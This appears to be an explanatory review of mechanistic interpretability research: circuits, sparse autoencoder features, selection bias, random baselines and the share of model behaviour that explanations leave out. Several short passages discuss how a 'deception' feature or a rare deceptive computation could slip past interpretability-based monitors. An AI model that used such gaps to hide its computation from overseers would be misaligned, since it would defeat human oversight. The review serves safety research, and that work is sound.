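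The most interesting of them were the *correct-letter heads*, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. This was surprising because the label "B" comes before the text of answer B, and a transformer can't pass information backwards, so the label can't contain anything about what the answer says. Other heads attend to the text of the right answer and bring information about it to the end of the prompt. The correct-letter heads seem to use this information to pick out the matching label.

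They then tried to work out what information the heads use to match an answer to its label. They could compress each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting its performance on these questions. In the head with the largest effect, the keys for the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron. A plausible explanation was that the head represents a label's place in a list, such as "second item", whatever the label is.

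To test this, the researchers changed the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the answers had little effect. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads hardly seemed to contribute. So the heads appear to use a mixture of "second item in a list" and something specific to the letter B. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe what the heads do, but warned that its variable names were only roughly right.

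Much else remained obscure:

- The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them, and nobody could satisfactorily explain why.
- Some heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer was correct.
- The researchers treated each MLP as a single unit, so they didn't learn what its neurons were doing.
- They studied the end of the circuit closely but left most of the earlier parts unexplored.

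The researchers called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". The methods did carry over, in that they could pick 45 components out of thousands. Some concepts from small models were useful too. When patching single components gave confusing results, the researchers suspected backup behaviour of the kind Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. But they had no explanation from a small model to carry over, because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task.

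### Behaviours that small models lack

Lieberum and colleagues scored three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU both by whether the model gave the correct letter and by whether it assigned the highest probability to the correct answer's text. Guessing would score 25%.

| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

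The 7-billion-parameter model evidently knew some of the answers but couldn't match them to letters. The researchers confirmed this with questions that required no knowledge, such as which of four options was the same as a given piece of text. Only the largest model did better than chance. The smaller ones had learned that the answer should be A, B, C or D, but not how to choose among them. Nobody could have discovered the correct-letter heads by studying these smaller models, because they lacked the ability to pick the correct letter.

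The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in their training data, not because the task was inherently hard. Models have improved since then, and the MIB benchmark now includes multiple-choice tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers who wait may find that a small model has acquired the behaviour they want to study. Waiting is an uncomfortable plan for dangerous behaviour, though, because the largest models would have it first.

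Researchers can also train a small model to behave in a way it would not have developed by itself, such as pursuing a hidden goal. They can then test their methods on a model for which they already know the right answer. But a goal planted with a few thousand training examples may have a much simpler mechanism than one that a frontier model develops during training, so a method that finds the planted mechanism could miss the more complex one.

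## How are interpretable features selected, and does selection flatter the picture?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so researchers can test every one and publish the results. But a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, and nobody will ever look at most of them, so what readers believe about features depends on which ones they see.

Suppose a dictionary has ten million features and only 1% of them are clear. The team would still have 100,000 genuine examples to choose from, so it could print the same thirty features whether 1% of its dictionary was clear or 99%.

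A random sample of 100 features is enough to tell these cases apart. If 90 of them are clear, the share of clear features in the whole dictionary is probably between 83% and 94%. Researchers can also publish every feature, as Bricken and colleagues did for their one-layer model, by putting them online where anyone can look up even the uninteresting ones.

### Where selection comes in

Selection starts well before anyone picks examples for a paper. Researchers choose a layer of the model, which affects how easy the features are to name, since those in later layers tend to be less tied to single words. Then they choose a dictionary, and even dictionaries trained with identical settings can differ. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on the same data from Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting point. Each dictionary had 131,072 features, and only about 30% were shared across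 dictionaries.

The other 70% may still describe something real, because there can be several reasonable ways to divide the same activations. But a feature that one team writes about may not exist in another team's dictionary, and a team that trains several dictionaries can write about the one with the best examples.

Once the features are labelled, a researcher interested in deception will probably search the labels for that word and study the features that come up. To check what a feature means, the researcher usually looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Finally, the researcher chooses which features to print.

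Each of these five choices can be sensible, and there is little point in printing features that nobody understands. But the effects of the choices multiply. If each one doubled the share of clear features, a model with 3% clear features would yield a paper with 96%.

### What the strongest activations hide

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, published by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues in 2021, is the best-known warning about judging neurons by their top examples. Within one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated a BERT neuron often had an obvious theme. In another dataset, the same neuron's top sentences could have a different, equally obvious theme. Each theme fit its sentences but described the neuron poorly, partly because each dataset covered only a narrow range of English.

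Top examples also can't show when a feature fails to fire. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described one such failure, *feature absorption*. A dictionary may have a feature that seems to mean "this word begins with S" but does not fire on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" fires instead and also encodes the first letter.

The sparsity penalty encourages gaps in what a feature detects. Suppose the activations for "short" combine two features at right angles, "begins with S" and "the word short", each with a strength of 1. The penalty counts total strength, so it is 2. If the dictionary learns a single direction that combines the two, it can reproduce the same activations with one feature of strength √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and "begins with S" no longer fires on "short". Someone who looks only at the top examples of "begins with S"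 will see words that begin with S and won't notice that "short" is missing. The gap is harmless in spelling, but a feature labelled "deception" could have gaps too, and a monitor that relied on it would miss those cases.

In a comment on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Leo Gao proposed the stricter standard that researchers be able to give a necessary and sufficient explanation of when a feature activates, one that covers all the inputs that activate it and no others.

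### Letting models grade the labels

Nobody can label a million features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. Then a model that sees only the description has to make predictions from it. There are three common tests:

- In *simulation*, the model predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real strengths.
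- In *detection*, the model picks out the passages in which the feature fires.
- In *fuzzing*, the model sees passages with some tokens marked, and decides in which passages the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use the other two methods. They usually report the chance that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1.

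Automated scoring makes it practical to evaluate a random sample of features instead of ones a researcher picked. But these scores measure only how well a description predicts activations, and trivial features are the easiest to describe. A feature that fires on the word "Tuesday" can score perfectly, although finding that word doesn't require a learned dictionary. The results also depend on which texts the researchers use. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to split a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings, and revises its descriptions to raise their correlation with the neuron's activations. It characterises each neuron by the texts that activate it strongly, so it could produce a high-scoring description that is wrong about how the neuron behaves on other texts.

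### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what an interpretability score measures by applying it to models that had learned nothing, as well as to trained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the activations of both the real and the randomised models. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

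In many settings, the features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The researchers also ran a control in which every token got a new random vector each time it appeared. Scores in this control were close to chance, so the test can give low scores.

The likely explanation is that a random network still preserves much of its input. "Tuesday" enters as the same vector every time, and the random layers transform it in much the same way, so an SAE can find a direction that means "Tuesday". The control removes this consistency.

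Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They used entropy,

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where *p(t)* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. (With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3.) In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later features are more abstract. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise. So the trained features really were different, but the standard scores did not register the difference. The team does not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

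The effect of model size is a problem for anyone who validates methods on small models first. When Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check on one-layer transformers, the scores did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in the smallest Pythia model, but it narrowed in the largest. The result may also be specific to language. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that rare words correspond to meaning in a way that rare chess positions may not.

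### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists demonstrated a similar problem in 2009. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan in the usual way. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise produce about 500 false positives.

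Similarly, in a dictionary of ten million features, a one-in-a-million coincidence should turn up about ten times, and a researcher who searches for striking features will tend to find those ten.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about films or English. Several of the main directions in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

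A basic safeguard is to run every analysis on randomised copies of the network as well. For example, if a probe is right 70% of the time on a trained model and 65% of the time on random copies, training accounts for only five percentage points of its accuracy. In a test of this method with probes, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects were much smaller.

Méloux and colleagues call beating the random baseline "a very low bar", because the data often fit several incompatible explanations equally well. Statisticians call such a problem *not identifiable*. Méloux had earlier found hundreds of consistent interpretations for circuits in a tiny XOR network. A feature that beats the baseline reflects something the network learned in training, but its label could still be wrong. The team wants researchers to state which questions an explanation is meant to answer and how confident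 they are that it is the right one.

### An audit of whole populations

All these controls suggest that selection makes models look easier to understand than they are. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field made the opposite mistake with neurons. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers came to see neurons as hopeless to interpret because of a few misread examples, some of which Cammarata had helped to publish.

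The most famous example used to support superposition in image models was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Another example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says no later neuron does this. It was the only such circuit the original team showed, and Cammarata knows of no other. If Cammarata is right, the case for superposition in image models rested partly on a hand-picked example.

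The last layer of InceptionV1 was another reason for pessimism, since almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture. Ordinary improvements to it, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for all kinds of cars, but did not mix unrelated things.

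For language models, the essay gives rough counts instead of examples. A neuron in Qwen3-32B can have a strongly positive or strongly negative activation, and Cammarata treats each sign, or *pole*, separately. In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. In the same year, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

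The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and judged whole neurons by how well automated descriptions predicted their activations. The 90% figure counts poles and depends on what the auditors count as one job. Cammarata says that the essay is an informal working hypothesis and that its percentages depend on the choice of thresholds.

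The essay's neuron for the *Titanic* also responds, at weaker activations, to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the era. Whether it has one meaning or several depends on whether these count as offshoots of the *Titanic*. Cammarata explains such cases by *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron acquires related meanings one after another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

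This may well be how neurons develop, but it makes the claim harder to test. With enough intermediate steps, an ingenious person can connect almost any two things. A good control would be to give the same judges a mix of inputs from several neurons and see how often they still find one main job.

### Do the weak activations matter?

If weak activations have little effect on what the model does, judging neurons by their strongest ones is much less misleading than the BERT study suggests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of weak activations in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. They removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts on each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%.

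They also tested descriptions written by AI agents:

- A model that read the description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

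The repair test is the most impressive because it checks the description against what the neuron does for the model, as well as when it fires. The 95% is weaker than it sounds, partly because random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, passages about Utah would be harder. Strong activations are also rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the description is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of a million passages, the description would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so the neuron would fire strongly in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

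Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic. They argue that a neuron's important firings serve a small number of functions, which a short description can capture. This claim is more careful than the essay's title and better supported by evidence.

### Replies from other researchers

The essay was received enthusiastically online, but several researchers were unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far. These comments came before the technical paper, which answers part of Potts's objection. The Information's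 *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI, whose chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire. Money may therefore be at stake, which makes independent checks more valuable.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended Goodfire's sparsity test from one model to 23. It kept the 2.9% limit on the rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token.

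| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased. The number needed can reach 286,000 for a single token. Most of these presumably have little to do with any given research question, but someone has to work out which. The study also found that Goodfire had left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main function.

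The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim agrees that neurons may be cleaner than people thought, but worries that top examples give a "plausible but incomplete story". Heimersheim still thinks superposition is more likely than not, because language models seem to perform more separate computations, including fact lookups, than they have neurons. Cammarata found no superposition in some experiments that reduced a layer to ten neurons, but Heimersheim points out that superposition works well only with many neurons, so it was unlikely to appear there.

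Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two. Linsefors thinks the residual stream probably holds more features than it has dimensions, because it has to carry so much, but that this would create too much interference in the MLP neurons. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and researchers would still need dictionaries, or something like them, to read the residual stream.

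The choice of inputs matters here as much as it did with BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results come from and suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unusual inputs like these, and a random sample of ordinary text would contain few of them.

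### What a named neuron can do

Neurons could be useful even if the 90% figure is wrong. Jasmine Shone, of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic tested this in open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They describe a neuron as a kind of built-in steering vector. When it fires, it adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. A researcher can therefore use the activation to detect something and the vector to steer the model, without training an SAE or labeling any examples.

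The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. So a developer who already has good labels has little reason to prefer a neuron as a detector. Neurons are more attractive when nobody has examples of the behaviour yet. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

Their other post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, shows how a label can accurately describe when a neuron activates but miss what it does. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, since the tool is called John the Ripper. Its inputs alone make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron, and an automated description of when it activates does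 not mention John.

Neurons seemed much tidier when Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to it. This partly answers Heimersheim, since a model that combines neurons this way doesn't need a separate neuron for each fact. But it also means no single neuron explains how the model recalls a fact.

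An explanation of a behaviour has to include how the named parts work together. In Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, the labels "detects opening brackets" and "measures depth" would both have been correct, but a researcher could not have learned from either that the model fails on long lists.

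## How much of a model do current explanations leave out?

An autoencoder's dictionary of features would reproduce only part of what the model computes, even if every feature had an accurate label. Researchers measure the missing part in several ways, and the same autoencoder can score nearly perfectly on one measure and poorly on another.

### From variance to loss

The simplest measure compares the reconstruction *x̂* with the real activation *x* over many tokens. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to make SAEs more stable, defines it as

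variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

where *μ* is the average activation. A perfect autoencoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. Whatever is missing from 1 is the fraction of variance unexplained.

This measure treats all directions in the activations alike, but the model may ignore some large ones and depend heavily on some small ones. So researchers also run the model on the reconstruction and see how much its loss rises. (The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.) They usually convert the result into a score:

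loss recovered = (L₀ − L′) / (L₀ − L)

Here *L* is the model's normal loss, *L′* is its loss with the autoencoder inserted, and *L₀* is its loss when the activations at that layer are all zero.

As an invented example, suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 with the layer zeroed and to 2.2 with the autoencoder inserted. The loss recovered is (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 98%. A weak baseline inflates this score, since a loss of 12.0 is worse than guessing at random among 100,000 tokens. Setting the residual stream to zero halfway through a model erases everything it has computed so far, so almost any reconstruction does much better.

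### Converting loss into compute

A more demanding measure is how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. This requires a scaling law. The usual one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the work behind Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was, because text is partly unpredictable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

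Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so for a fixed budget *C*, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. At that split, both terms above *E* shrink at the same rate, in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^(−0.178). The compute needed for a loss of 2.2, as a share of the compute needed for 2.0, is therefore

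((2.0 − 1.8172) / (2.2 − 1.8172))^(1/0.178) ≈ 0.016

The model that "recovered" 98% of its loss performs like one trained with 1.6% of the original's compute. The formula gives about 47 billion parameters and 880 billion tokens for a loss of 2.0, but only 5.6 billion parameters and 117 billion tokens for a loss of 2.2.

These numbers are only illustrative. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the answer is 3.9% instead of 1.6%, although the two fits use much the same data. The answer is sensitive to the constants because a good model's loss is close to *E*, so a small change in *E* greatly changes how much room for improvement is left.

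Lucius Bushnaq, now a researcher at Goodfire, argued in 2024 that people outside the field did not realise how much autoencoders damage models, partly because papers report the increase in loss on a linear scale. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Under the same scaling law, raising the loss from 4.0 to 4.2 is equivalent to losing about 39% of the training compute, whereas raising it from 2.0 to 2.2 is equivalent to losing more than 98%. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute, or less.

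Others in the discussion agreed about the problem but pointed out that the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find. The conversion is also easy to misread. A model at 1.6% of the compute has lost the equivalent of the last small improvement in prediction, which takes a lot of compute to achieve, but not necessarily 98.4% of its mechanisms.

### The GPT-4 autoencoder

The best score Bushnaq knew of came from OpenAI. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, taken from one layer about five sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure. But when GPT-4 ran on the reconstructed activations, its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The team preferred the compute figure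 and mentioned the 98.2% only in a footnote.

A larger dictionary would have done better, but perhaps not by much. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their results levels off with 9% of the variance unexplained, however much compute is used to train the autoencoder. If the curve holds far beyond the range they tested, an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still leave about 15% unexplained. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed more features to reach the same error. The team suggested that activations might contain another kind of structure or, in the extreme case, noise, which no dictionary can compress.

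The 10% figure measures how much the features reproduce, whether or not anyone understands them. Gao and colleagues thought that many randomly sampled activations of the GPT-4 features did not yet have a single clear meaning. In a stricter test on GPT-2 small, they replaced each feature's real activations with ones predicted from an automatically generated explanation, a list of short token patterns, and measured the model's loss. These explanations accounted for more of the model than a list of common word pairs would, which is a weak baseline.

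Perfect reconstruction would not be enough either, because it is possible without simplifying anything. A model's own neurons reproduce its activations exactly, and so would an autoencoder with a separate feature for every possible activation.

### Dark matter

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors themselves. They took autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 9 billion parameters and tried to predict each error from the activation, using only a linear map *B*:

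x − x̂ = Bx + nonlinear error

The map predicted about half of the error on average, which it could not have done if the errors were pure noise, though this ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. The size of the error was even more predictable. The tokens that a small dictionary reconstructed badly were mostly the same ones that larger dictionaries reconstructed badly.

The two parts of the error behaved differently as dictionaries grew. The linear part shrank, so it probably contains features that small dictionaries had not yet learned. The nonlinear part hardly changed in the middle layers. For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* gives a fitted curve of

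fraction unexplained ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

where *W* is the number of features. This works out to about 31% with 16,000 features and 22% with a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. The nonlinear part accounts for about 12%, assuming that it stays constant in dictionaries larger than anyone had trained.

To find out what the nonlinear part contains, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part separately. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were harder to describe. A more thorough search for the best combination of existing features reduced the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. When the researchers restored one part at a time, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. So the model uses what is in the nonlinear error, even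 though that error doesn't look much like a sum of missing features.

### What newer methods achieve

Some of the lost performance is fairly easy to recover. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tunes a trained autoencoder to reduce the loss it causes. Adding a small linear correction after the autoencoder, with no new features, achieved about 60% of that improvement. Part of the lost performance therefore comes from how the autoencoder assembles its output, so a better score after such a repair doesn't necessarily mean that the autoencoder captures anything new.

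A different approach is to stop decomposing activations. Bushnaq illustrated one reason with an imaginary model that knows a thousand animals and stores each as a combination of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use size, whether of animals, houses or economies. A circuit that uses size will seem to have a thousand connections if a dictionary lists the animals, and the elephant circuit will seem to have fifty if it lists the attributes. Either dictionary can reconstruct the activations perfectly and still make one kind of circuit look more complicated than it is. One reader objected that the animals in this example are only bundles of attributes, so the attributes are the real features. Bushnaq replied that some circuits treat a bundle as a unit, and that nobody would recognise those circuits in a diagram made only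 of attributes.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the weights instead. Its method splits each of the 24 attention and MLP weight matrices in a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces and estimates which pieces matter for each token. About 10,000 pieces were in use overall, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token.

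They also measured how much of the model's performance the pieces preserved. Their version of the compute measure is the point in training when the original model had the same loss as the pieces. The table's linear score, which is not theirs, compares each loss with the loss from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens, which is about 10.8.

| Pieces left on | Loss | Linear score | Compute recovered |
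|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 98% | 27% |
| Only pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 97% | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96% | 8% |

The 82% figure is the least interesting, because leaving every piece on is almost the same as running the original model. An explanation has to pick out the pieces that matter for a particular input, and when only those are kept, the method recovers between 8% and 27%. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this compares well with OpenAI's 10%, especially since OpenAI replaced only one layer of GPT-4, while Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed nearly a whole model. But their model is tiny, and comparing against an early stage of one model's training is different from comparing against a separate model trained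 efficiently with less compute.

They also searched for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces that would do the most damage when left partly on. The outputs' KL divergence from the original model's was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so these pieces could severely disrupt the model. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, but they concede that theirs is not at all robust to the longer searches.

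*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a related method to larger models, including Qwen-3-8B. Papers still rarely report compute recovered, though. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one other method with a published figure, the GPT-4 autoencoder from two years earlier.

### Replacing several layers

A circuit usually runs through many layers, so explaining one in terms of features means replacing activations in several places at once. The errors then build up. Suppose the autoencoder at one layer makes an error *e₁*. The next layer receives *x* + *e₁* instead of *x*, and its output changes by roughly *Je₁*, where *J* describes how strongly that layer responds to small changes in its input. A second autoencoder then adds its own error:

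total error ≈ Je₁ + e₂

The layer may amplify or dampen the first error. The second error may also be larger than usual, because the autoencoder learned from clean activations and now receives distorted ones.

Even if the effects only add up, four replacements that each raised the loss by 0.2 would bring it to 2.8 in the invented example above. The loss recovered would still be 92%, but under the corrected scaling law, the equivalent compute would be less than 0.01% of the original. In practice, the errors may overlap or partly cancel, so the real result could be better or worse.

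Researchers can train all the replacements together to match the model's final output, which lets later ones compensate for earlier mistakes. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with *transcoders*, sparse dictionaries that imitate what an MLP does to its input, by replacing all four MLPs in their small model. With each method's standard training, theirs preserved more of the model's performance for a given number of active parts. When they trained both to match the final output, the clear advantage disappeared, but the transcoders did worse when test conditions differed from those in training. This suggests the transcoders had partly learned to produce the right answer under specific conditions instead of imitating each layer. Attribution graphs, which trace a single answer through such replacements, include error terms for what the replacements miss.

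### Is the unexplained part dangerous?

Even a small unexplained remainder can hide a dangerous computation. Suppose a deceptive computation is active on one token in a million, and an autoencoder misses it, adding 5 to the loss on that token. The average loss rises by only 0.000005, far too little to notice. An autoencoder could explain 99.9% of the variance and still miss this computation every time.

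Rare mechanisms may also be the most likely to be left out. Engels and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that autoencoders learned concepts such as cities and chemical elements in a predictable order based on how often they occurred. The linear part of the error seems to contain features that autoencoders have not yet learned, so rare features are probably overrepresented in it. Few of these are likely to be dangerous, since most rare concepts are things like obscure towns.

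On the other hand, what an explanation leaves out can have little effect on the model's predictions, even when it is a large share. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, around 50 per token, and added a trained linear correction to their output. In Gemma 3 4B, this left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did, yet the model's predictions stayed closer to the original. The pattern held in other models. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore makes little difference to what the model does. However, when the researchers looked for features that responded to particular two-word phrases, they found them for about 76% of the phrases with a transcoder and almost none with neurons.

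Researchers have also disagreed about whether autoencoder errors are unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that these errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size did. Follow-up studies found that this difference disappeared when they compared the errors with shifts towards another real activation instead of shifts in a random direction. So the errors seem to do about as much damage as other changes in directions the model uses.

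Testing a behaviour directly would be more informative than measuring the size of the remainder. If researchers know how to trigger a dangerous behaviour, they can run the model on the reconstruction and see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the explained part is enough to produce it. If it disappears while similar harmless abilities remain, the remainder probably contains something it needs. Readers of Bushnaq's post proposed a more general test that compares exam scores by subject with and without the autoencoder. Bushnaq also recommended talking to the degraded model to find out how it had become worse. None of these methods helps with behaviours that nobody knows how to trigger, which worry safety researchers most.

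### Can anyone explain a model in full?

What current explanations leave out may be a sign that the whole aim of mechanistic interpretability is wrong. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that neural networks are complex systems, like weather or brains, whose overall behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists, for example, forecast rain without tracking molecules. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has criticised mechanistic interpretability for years.

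Their main argument is that any explanation short enough to understand must leave out part of what the model does. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. If a kilobyte were enough to capture what the model does, they reason, the model could have been far smaller to begin with. The omitted parts, they argue, will be the edge cases, where no simple rule works and where the risks often are. They add that a decade of methods, from saliency maps for image classifiers to sparse autoencoders, produced excitement but little that lasted, and they cite Google DeepMind's decision to put less effort into autoencoders after disappointing results.

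The compression argument is strong against the idea that a complete explanation could fit on one page, but few researchers expect to produce one. Much of a model's size probably goes to storing facts, and researchers can understand how a model retrieves facts without knowing every fact it stores. Even if the full explanation is long, the part needed to answer any one question can be short. Still, the results from Bushnaq and colleagues' small model partly support Hendrycks and Hiscott. The model uses 205 pieces per token, so a full account of how it processes a ten-word sentence would cover about 2,000 uses of pieces, as well as how the pieces interact.

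The point about edge cases is harder to answer, though researchers have found some edge cases using partial explanations. For example, OpenAI's sparse model fails on long nested lists, and GPT-2 small makes mistakes when a sentence mentions Mary twice. In the discussion of Bushnaq's post, one commenter guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite a large loss in equivalent compute, and wanted researchers to judge them by how much they help with practical tasks.

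Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, by finding patterns across many neurons that represent concepts such as honesty and then strengthening or suppressing those patterns. They point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than their organisation. Their approach still leaves much of the model unexplained, because a pattern for honesty accounts for a very small part of a model's activations. The model could still mislead people in ways the pattern doesn't capture. The advantage of this approach is that researchers can use it without first explaining the rest of the model.

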